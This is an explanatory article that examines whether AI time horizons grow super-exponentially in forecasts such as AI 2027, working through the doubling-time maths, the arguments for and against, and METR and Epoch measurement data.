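# Super-exponential growth assumptions in AI takeoff forecasts, and what simpler models predict without them

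## What does super-exponential growth mean in an AI forecast?

Many AI forecasts choose a measure of AI capability, fit a curve to its past values, and extend the curve until it reaches a level that represents some milestone, such as an AI that can do all of a company's programming. The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at a fixed interval. In super-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time, or less input, than the one before, and under some formulas the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

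The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave weight to such a formula in AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by December. The group's later AI Futures Model keeps a super-exponential term, but other forecasters have built models without one.

### Task length as a measure of capability

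The quantity in these forecasts is usually the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR assembles software tasks, records or estimates how long each takes skilled people, and has AI systems attempt them. The systems complete nearly all the tasks that take a person under a minute, but their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's results, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success is the system's 50% time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, define the measure more generally, so that an AI with an R% time horizon of length T succeeds, on average, at R% of the tasks that take humans time T.

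A three-hour horizon therefore means that the tasks take people three hours, though the AI may finish one in ten minutes. A horizon has to be reported with its success rate, because in the METR data that Lifland and Jurkovic used, raising the required rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizon to about a fifth. They measure horizons in working time, so a one-week horizon means 40 hours of labour and a one-year horizon means 2,000. They also add their own condition that the AI must do the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

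The human times come from people who succeeded, so the measure gives odd results on very hard tasks. Filan (2026) describes an example in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP with Eli Lifland as guest. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time. The AI's 50% horizon then counts as shorter than an hour, though hardly any human could match the AI on those tasks.

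### Compute, software and research speed

An AI company can improve its systems by training them with more compute, meaning more calculation on more or better chips. It can also improve its software, the algorithms and data that turn compute into capability. Software efficiency measures software progress since a reference date. A method with a software efficiency of 3 gets the same result from one unit of compute as the older method got from three. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a company that trains with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient raises its effective compute thirtyfold. Forecasters usually measure effective compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a logarithmic scale on which steady percentage growth is a straight line.

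AI can also speed up the work of improving AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, defines the AI R&D speedup (or "AI R&D progress multiplier") by comparing two versions of the same company. One uses AI in its software research and the other is not allowed to. Neither is allowed to add much compute. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the speedup is 5.

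That figure covers only software research. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that software supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and compute the other half. On that split, speeding up software research by a factor of 5 makes overall progress three times as fast (half of 5 plus half of 1). Coding uplift, the speedup in programming, is a different number. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman programmer would make coding about 100 times as fast but software research only 5 times as fast, because experiments take time to run and people still have to decide what to try next.

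The speedup compares AI-assisted researchers with unassisted ones who face the same remaining problems, not this year's pace with last year's. Lifland gave Filan the extreme example of an AI with a million-fold speedup that would still make very little progress because its methods were already close to the limit of what algorithms can achieve.

### Milestones, timelines and takeoff

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to. The first milestone in AI 2027 is the superhuman coder (SC). Using 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers, and each copy would do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Model instead uses the automated coder (AC), which has neither 30-fold requirement and only has to replace the company's human coders, matching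 their productivity without AI help. The AC is a less demanding milestone, so a forecaster's AC and SC dates should differ even if the rest of the forecast is the same.

Neither kind of coder needs research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has this skill and, as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, does the whole job of the best human researcher, again 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies. Their next step is a superintelligent AI researcher. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between it and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and the median. If, for illustration, the best researcher were worth four median ones, this AI would be worth sixteen of the best. Superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead in every cognitive task, not just AI research.

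A timeline is the time from now until a milestone such as the automated coder. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, though forecasters differ on when it starts. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it from the superhuman coder and estimate a median of about one year, assuming no increase in training compute. Super-exponential growth can enter the timeline, the takeoff or both. A forecaster who assumes it for the time horizon is making a claim only about the timeline.

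### Doublings that shrink

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes T months and each later doubling takes d times as long as its predecessor. Then N doublings take

T + Td + Td² + … + Td^(N−1) = T(1 − d^N)/(1 − d) months.

(You can check this by multiplying the sum by d and subtracting the result from the original, which leaves T − Td^N.) When d equals 1, the formula does not apply and the total is N times T. When d is below 1, d^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into T/(1 − d) months.

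An example with invented numbers, not meant as a forecast, shows how much depends on d. In it, the horizon starts at 3 hours, the first doubling takes 4 months, and the milestone is 16 doublings away. Sixteen doublings multiply the horizon by 65,536, to 196,608 hours, or about 98 working years.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 16 doublings | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
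|---|---|---|
| 10% longer (d = 1.1) | 143.8 months | never |
| the same (d = 1) | 64 months | never |
| 1% shorter (d = 0.99) | 59.4 months | 400 months |
| 10% shorter (d = 0.9) | 32.6 months | 40 months |
| 20% shorter (d = 0.8) | 19.4 months | 20 months |

In the super-exponential branch of their April 2025 model, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. In the illustration, this roughly halves the time needed for 16 doublings, from 64 months to 32.6, and the sixteenth takes only 25 days. The early difference is easy to miss on a noisy chart, since the first four doublings take 13.8 months with the cut and 16 without it. The row for d = 0.99 supports Lifland's remark to Filan that growth at that value counts as super-exponential, but there are too few doublings for the reductions to compound into much.

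Shrinking doubling times also change which inputs matter to the forecast. If doubling times are constant, raising the horizon required for the milestone tenfold, to 980 working years, adds 13 months. With d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite only 7.4 months after the original milestone, so no increase in the requirement can add more than that. But the forecast becomes much more sensitive to d. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.8 brings the date of an infinite horizon forward from 40 months to 20.

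A smooth curve through the doublings for d = 0.9 is H(t) = 3 × (1 − t/40)^(−6.58), with H in hours and t in months. It grows at a rate proportional to H^1.15, while an exponential curve grows at a rate proportional to H. This slightly larger exponent accounts for the whole difference between the curves, including the finite-time singularity, the date at which the formula reaches infinity. In classic hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to H².

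Growth can be super-exponential without any such date. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3 as long as the first, and so on, then sixteen doublings take 13.5 months, less than in any row of the table. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so does the total time, so the horizon is finite at every date. A singularity occurs only if doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as they do when each is a constant fraction of the previous one.

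### Where the acceleration comes from

A forecaster can build acceleration into the capability curve by assuming that doubling an AI's time horizon takes less additional progress as the horizon gets longer. Going from one-month to two-month tasks would then take less progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic call this the "inherent" source of acceleration. It would operate even if AI never helped with research and the inputs to AI grew at a steady rate. This is the assumption in dispute. Lifland told Filan that, when he built the 2025 model, he thought the trend should probably be super-exponential but doubted that there was much empirical support, and several other people disagreed. He settled on a 45% chance of super-exponential growth, 45% of exponential growth and 10% of something slower.

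In the AI Futures Model, the ratio d is called the doubling difficulty growth factor and applies to orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of months. The two versions are equivalent as long as effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, but they differ when that rate changes. If each doubling needs 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last, and the number of orders of magnitude gained per year also drops by 10% from one doubling to the next, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth over time is an ordinary exponential. The singularity therefore occurs at a particular level of effective compute rather than on a particular date. If the first doubling needs 0.3 orders of magnitude and d is 0.9, the curve reaches infinity after effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold. A company whose effective compute levels off before that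 point never reaches the singularity.

Even without such a term, growth can become super-exponential when AI does AI research. More capable AI speeds up AI R&D, which makes software efficiency and therefore effective compute grow faster, so the next, more capable AI arrives sooner. If d is exactly 1, every doubling of the horizon needs the same gain in effective compute. If AI assistance then makes effective compute grow twice as fast in orders of magnitude per year, a doubling that used to take four months takes two. Whether this loop keeps accelerating or fades depends on whether the AI's research ability improves faster than further software improvements get harder to find.

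The "exponential" label in the AI 2027 timelines model can mislead because it describes the horizon trend before any allowance for automated research. A simulation under that setting still accelerates once AI begins to speed up research. Someone can therefore reject the inherent super-exponential term and still expect faster-than-exponential progress.

The growth of inputs such as compute may also accelerate. Steady exponential growth in compute yields only steady doublings of the horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tentatively attributes the horizon's steady seven-month doubling between 2019 and 2025 to exponential growth in compute then. If the horizon followed compute alone, a switch from tripling compute each year to multiplying it by nine would halve the doubling time, because ninefold growth adds twice as many orders of magnitude each year.

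Slower growth in inputs would make each doubling take more calendar time, whatever the value of d, and Lifland expects this to happen if AI does not automate much work soon. He told Filan that investment and chip production cannot keep growing at their recent pace. He guessed that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had been at least tripling its research staff, which it could not keep up into the 2030s.

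An inherent term, research feedback and accelerating inputs can all produce the same upward bend on a chart of time horizon against release date, but they depend on different conditions. If compute and staff grew at a constant rate, any bend due to accelerating inputs would disappear. If researchers also couldn't use AI, any bend due to feedback would disappear too. Only the inherent term would still make each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last.

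### What infinity means in the formula

An AI has an infinite 50% time horizon if its success rate never falls to 50%, however long the task. Lifland's argument to Filan starts from an AI that would probably beat the best human at virtually any task. Such an AI would nearly always succeed at every task length, so METR would have no finite horizon to measure. But an AI could have an infinite 50% horizon and still fail often. Suppose an AI completes nearly all short tasks, and its success rate falls as tasks lengthen but levels off at 60%. It would still fail at four in ten of the longest tasks, and its 80% horizon might be a single day.

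Quantities like computing power and economic output cannot become infinite, so a formula with a singularity will stop describing them at some point before the singularity date. For example, some mathematical models fit world population growth with a hyperbolic curve up to the early 1970s, after which population grew more slowly than the curve.

A forecast that uses such a formula can be right even though infinite growth is impossible, because the formula only has to hold until the milestone. In the illustration with d = 0.9, the milestone arrives after sixteen doublings, at 32.6 months, more than seven months before the singularity. To challenge the forecast on these grounds, a critic has to argue that doubling times would stop shrinking at some time horizon between 3 hours and 98 working years.

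Agreeing that the horizon must become infinite one day does little to settle when. Filan suggested to Lifland that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data well and put the infinite date in 2045 instead of 2027, perhaps with equal justification. Lifland replied that forecasters can't avoid this dependence on intuition until they have a trend that more of them agree on how to extrapolate.

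## Why might each doubling of the time horizon come faster than the last?

Lifland's case for a super-exponential time horizon rests more on theory than on measurement. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, argued that neither data nor theory justified the forecast's curve. Lifland set out his case in December 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and said that the recent speed-up in measured horizons was not strong evidence. He conceded that his thinking had been underdeveloped when AI 2027 came out, but after more thought he concluded that he should have given super-exponential growth more than 45% weight.

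### The infinite-horizon argument

An AI with a success rate of at least 80% on every task that expert humans can do would have an infinite 80% time horizon. No exponential curve ever reaches infinity, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, concluded that the long-run trend must be faster than exponential if anyone ever builds such a system.

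Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument in April 2025 but did not endorse it. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats people, so even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer. METR's human testers also did worse on longer tasks. The blogger titotal pointed out that this was the only one of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments that required an infinite horizon.

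By December, Lifland thought an infinite horizon was likely. His definition gives the AI working time and compute in proportion to the length of the task, so an AI that plans better than people might succeed more often on long tasks than on short ones. Its success rate might also fall as tasks get longer but level off above 80%. The horizon would be finite only if the rate eventually dropped below 80%, at some enormous task length. Lifland considers this substantially less likely than the alternatives, but not negligible.

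He tests the intuition by imagining a company's own coders sped up 100 times, so they can make 100 attempts in the time a normal coder makes one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, and the coders can tell when they have succeeded, their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^100. This passes 80% once p exceeds about 1.6%. With a million-fold speed-up, p has to exceed only about 1.6 in a million.

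These conditions are hard to meet, however. The attempts must be independent, but a coder who lacks a crucial idea may fail all 100 for the same reason. Someone must also be able to tell quickly whether the result is right, which nobody can do on many long projects. Finally, p must stay above the threshold at every task length, including lengths at which nobody has measured it.

Some of the disagreement is about what a horizon measures. If task length measured the number of steps or some other intrinsic difficulty, any AI, however capable, would still face tasks it couldn't do. Lifland follows METR in measuring task length by how long humans take, so an infinite horizon requires only that the AI can do whatever humans can do. This also answers titotal's objection that an infinite horizon, read literally, would mean a task that takes a person infinite time.

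The time horizon could therefore go to infinity even if an AI's underlying ability passed the human level at a steady pace, because the horizon is measured in human time. Lifland's best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, will instead rise in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially. That would be equivalent to ordinary exponential growth in the time horizon.

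Even if the time horizon must eventually become infinite, its growth does not have to become super-exponential within the forecast period. In the earlier illustration, steady four-month doublings reach the milestone after 64 months. The horizon could follow that exponential until the milestone and shoot up only afterwards, in which case the infinite-horizon argument would be correct but would not change the forecast date. AI Futures Project grants that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is near the critical level of effective compute. Lifland's best guess is that the change will be less abrupt and the acceleration will show earlier, but that is a separate judgement that does not follow from the horizon becoming infinite.

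*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the infinite-horizon argument comes close to begging the question. If exponential growth can never produce superintelligence, one could conclude either that the trend will accelerate or that the current path does not lead to superintelligence. The post leans towards the second conclusion. It also suggests that a superintelligence might have a finite horizon of thousands, millions or billions of years. Steady doublings at the illustration's pace would reach a horizon of a million working years in just under ten years, and a billion in thirteen.

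### Fewer new skills for longer tasks

An argument about skills bears more directly on when the curve might bend. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks is smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. They guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. As titotal confirmed, this guess roughly matches a 10% cut in effort with each doubling, since each gap spans about six doublings and six cuts of 10% leave 53% of the original effort.

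Lifland later gave a reason to expect each doubling to come faster. People do a months-long project by breaking it into parts, attempting one, and then moving on, trying again or revising the plan. This uses the same few skills repeatedly, such as planning, spotting promising directions and noticing mistakes. Very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task. So an AI going from one-minute to two-minute tasks has to learn many unrelated things, while one going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly has to get better at planning and correction. Lifland expects closely related skills to improve together, and therefore more suddenly.

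Using the same skills does not make a doubling easy. A project twice as long may need much more reliable planning, because later work depends on earlier decisions. The argument works only if a small improvement in planning is enough to double the length of project an AI can manage.

titotal argues that training data is a reason to expect later doublings to be harder. The internet has far more worked examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, and language models depend on huge numbers of examples. An amateur might get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. titotal admits to having no experience of AI research labs, but asks for a measurement of difficulty instead of a guess that one jump is "2x easier" than another.

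AIs' skills don't go together the way people's do. Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs lasting years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* observes that AIs can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. The post still finds inherent super-exponential growth plausible within five years, since an AI that could do a real week of someone's job could perhaps do a year of it by chaining weeks together. But METR's day-long tasks look more like work trials than a real day's work. By the time AIs can do a real week's work, their measured horizon may already be several months, so super-exponential growth would appear later on METR's chart than the argument suggests.

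### Repairing errors

An AI could also work for longer by fixing its mistakes, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE (software engineering) tasks* (2026). On a programming task with easily checked results, an AI can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until the tests pass. A bad decision slows the project but seldom ruins it. Greenblatt argues that an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its errors can have an infinite time horizon, so past some point each doubling must be easier than the one before.

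Greenblatt thinks that AIs have already passed that point on easily checked tasks that need no new ideas. As of March 2026, he tentatively put their 50% horizon on such tasks between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had AIs attempt two very large software projects and judged that they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work, though with low code quality and some supervision. These are one researcher's estimates from tasks he chose not to describe. They are evidence of a long horizon on this kind of task, but a faster exponential could also produce one. Greenblatt notes that companies find easily checked tasks easier to train on, which would speed up progress whether or not error repair produces a singularity.

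A simple model shows what error repair has to achieve. Suppose an AI makes fatal errors, meaning errors it never repairs, at a constant rate of λ per hour of task length. Its chance of finishing a task of length t without one is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives

50% time horizon = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.69/λ.

With an average of one fatal error every ten hours, λ is 0.1 per hour and the horizon is 6.9 hours. Halving λ doubles the horizon, so if λ halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months, which is plain exponential growth. The horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of capability only if λ reaches exactly zero there.

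Suppose the AI makes one serious mistake an hour and repairs 90% of them, which again gives a λ of 0.1. Repairing 95% doubles the horizon, and repairing 97.5% doubles it again. If each generation of AI halves the share of mistakes left unrepaired, the horizon doubles with each generation and growth is exponential. But if the repair rate rises by one percentage point per generation, the first doubling takes five generations, the next takes two and a half, and the horizon becomes infinite after ten. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore requires the share of unrepaired mistakes to shrink by a larger proportion each generation, which steady improvement at repair does not guarantee.

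*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, another LessWrong post, doubts that the share can ever reach zero. Language models choose their output partly at random, and the author knows of no method that reduces an error rate to exactly 0%. An AI can fail a long task because the task is too hard or because it has so many steps that the AI slips somewhere. METR's tasks mix the two causes. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, while an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades much faster, which takes more steps and more skill. If difficulty is what limits today's AIs, greater intelligence could produce super-exponential growth for a while, but if the limit is random slips, the author expects growth to stay exponential.

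The constant-λ model is too simple to rule out an infinite horizon, though. It implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of 4 to 6, so success in their data falls off more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate allows. This is likely because, as Greenblatt notes in a footnote to a Redwood Research essay, a 50% success rate mostly reflects some tasks being harder for the AI than others of the same length, and to a lesser extent random failure on a given task.

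The failure rate may also fall during a task, as the AI gets to know the project and builds up tests. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per hour and halves with every five hours of work. The success rate then levels off at 49%, and the 50% horizon is about 23 hours. With a modest improvement, so that the failure rate halves every four hours, success levels off at 56% and the 50% horizon is infinite, even though the AI can still make a fatal error at any moment. This is the levelling-off that Lifland has in mind. It does not require a perfect AI, but the failure rate must keep falling quickly over months and years of work, which requires much more than being able to fix bugs when a test fails.

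### From the arguments to a 10% cut

Even someone who accepts all three arguments needs further reasons to choose a curve in which each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. The time to the formula's singularity, T/(1 − d), depends on the first doubling time, T, and on d, but not on the starting horizon. With the AI 2027 values of 4.5 months and 0.9, it is 45 months, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. titotal reports that a Reddit user changed the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

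AI Futures Project answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, they must be harder for a much weaker AI. About 36 doublings separate 15 nanoseconds from 15 minutes, so with d = 0.9 the first would take about 16 years, not 4.5 months. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain why d should be 0.9, or why it should be the same at a horizon of one hour as at one year.

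Lifland tried to check the ratio d against his own experience of programming. He estimated how hard it would be to lengthen AIs' tasks fourfold from various starting points, then worked out what values of d his answers implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave about 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7, meaning he thought the later step would take only about a seventh as much progress. On these estimates, a constant d makes growth accelerate too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He kept d constant because he found no better function that was similarly simple, and set its median at 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fits past data badly. He does not consider his estimates strong evidence, but thinks they are substantial relative to the little evidence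 that exists.

Some of these arguments also fit other super-exponential curves. titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's early data, and they matched it about equally well. The curve in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last reached infinity by 2030. The other has no singularity and predicted a horizon of a few months for that year. The skills argument is compatible with either curve. Only the infinite-horizon argument favours a singularity, and it does not imply a date for one.

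Lifland agreed to remove one of the original arguments after titotal showed that it was wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would tilt the trend further towards super-exponential growth. Shrinking delays actually make progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it was.

### Is the horizon defined well enough?

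These disputes are partly about years-long tasks that no one has timed. The longest tasks in METR's 2025 suite took people about 30 hours, and Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin only at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. Kwa and colleagues warn that a horizon always depends on the kind of task and on the people who set the human times, and that long horizons are difficult to measure.

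Measured time horizons depend heavily on whose completion times define task length. When METR timed work on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it, so switching from one group to the other would change a horizon by two to four doublings. If the ratio were the same at every task length, the switch would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. But if familiarity with a project saves proportionally more time on longer tasks, the two groups' times would give different values of d for the same AIs.

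For tasks lasting months or years, even the human time is hard to define. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that people seldom write software for months without feedback and often work in teams, so a tester would have to decide how much feedback and help to allow before timing anyone. titotal first wrote that an AI able to do a thousand-year task would be a superintelligence, then withdrew the claim after readers objected that some existing software already took a thousand person-years of work. The value of d at long horizons depends on whether a year of work by a thousand people counts as a thousand-year task, which is a matter of definition.

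## Do the measurements show super-exponential growth?

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than they did before. Super-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would several other kinds of growth. METR's measurements also become unreliable at about the point where the competing curves start to separate.

### How METR calculates a doubling time

The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each AI's results puts its chance of success on a task that takes people time t at

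p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR then takes the AIs that set a record on release and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons against release date. The slope gives the doubling time.

A straight line on a log scale has only one doubling time, so a single fit cannot show acceleration. To look for it, METR has to refit the line to more recent releases and compare the slopes. METR did this in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using both its old set of tasks and a new one.

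| Releases included | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are shorter over later periods on both sets of tasks. But changing the tasks also cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the AIs were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the horizon of a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old horizons of the three earliest models instead of retesting them.

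In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had exaggerated growth, as it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raised those of strong ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, which is too little to account for the speed-up since 2024.

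After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted a record of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

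### Explanations for the speed-up

On the new suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, in March 2023, to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, in May 2024, which is half a doubling in fourteen months. Over the next fifteen months it doubled more than five times, reaching 214 minutes with GPT-5. These points could fit a smoothly steepening curve, two straight lines that meet in 2024, or a steep stretch that will later flatten out.

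Some early figures looked like smooth super-exponential growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But each single-year estimate depends on a handful of AIs, and these figures came from the old suite.

A single change of slope would mean that growth was exponential until something sped it up in 2024, and has been exponential at the faster rate since. The obvious candidate is the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

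The boost could also be temporary. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training reinforces whatever led to success. At first this used a small share of their compute, so they could scale it up very quickly. As a made-up example, suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold. It would use all of the training compute in under four years, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post written after the January update, predicted that this kind of limit would slow progress in 2026 or 2027. Even after such a slowdown, the gains would remain. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of 7-month doublings.

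Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The record horizon passed through that easier range in 2024 and early 2025, when steady improvement would have looked like acceleration. But this can't fully explain the trend, because the horizon also grew from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. That is a doubling every three to four months, in a range where Fithian found that difficulty does rise roughly steadily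 with the logarithm of human time.

Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project gave two reasons for not treating the speed-up as super-exponential growth. The first was that progress on other benchmarks had also sped up. The arguments for an inherent super-exponential term concern long tasks becoming easier relative to shorter ones, so they don't explain faster progress on tests that have nothing to do with task length. Faster progress in general explains both speed-ups. His second reason was that reinforcement-learning compute could not keep growing so fast.

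### A steady index and an accelerating horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the first of these reasons. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the index's best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score's growth therefore sped up once and then stayed nearly linear.

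A steady rise in a capability index is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon. Such an index gives each AI an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and predicts success from the gap between them. If doubling the length of a task always adds the same number of points to its difficulty, a steady rise in ability doubles the horizon at a steady rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the recent rate of 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Before April 2024, the index was rising by about 8 points a year, which implies a doubling time of seven to eight months. One change of slope in the index therefore roughly reproduces both the old seven-month trend in the horizon and the faster recent one.

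The horizon could also grow super-exponentially while the index rises in a straight line, but each doubling of the horizon would then have to take fewer index points than the last. If the first doubling took 5 points and each later one took 10% fewer than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after the index rose 50 points, which would take a little over three years at the recent pace. The index would continue to rise at the same rate through that date.

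How straight the index looks depends on how Epoch scales the scores, so its straightness is not neutral evidence. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra point represents the same improvement. If he is right, "exponential" and "linear" describe a particular measure rather than capability itself. A forecast of the time horizon can still be right or wrong, because the forecaster chose the scale in advance, but a straight line on one index can't show that underlying progress is steady.

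The events of 2026 fit Kokotajlo's first reason better than his second. The Epoch index did not show the slowdown that a limit on reinforcement learning would cause. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes the result as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

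Measurements inside Anthropic, however, suggest a second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that data from public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that data from the internal models rule this out.

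METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it calls this figure very uncertain. If that is right, most of the extra speed comes from research feedback and is weak evidence for the inherent term. Naam objects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

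### Which curve fits best?

In its original 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth over the whole period, but most of those models predate the speed-up.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used METR's older data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper fitted a sigmoid, a curve that starts out exponential and then levels off, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, where the curve's growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

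The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. When error is measured in squared minutes, missing a three-second horizon by a factor of ten adds less than 1 to the total, while missing the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about 300. The last few models therefore determine the score, which METR did not fit its curve to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

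Later models have far exceeded this sigmoid's implied ceiling. A sigmoid of this form reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the record horizon in mid-2025 was around 100 minutes on the old suite, which implies a ceiling near 200 minutes. Eight months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

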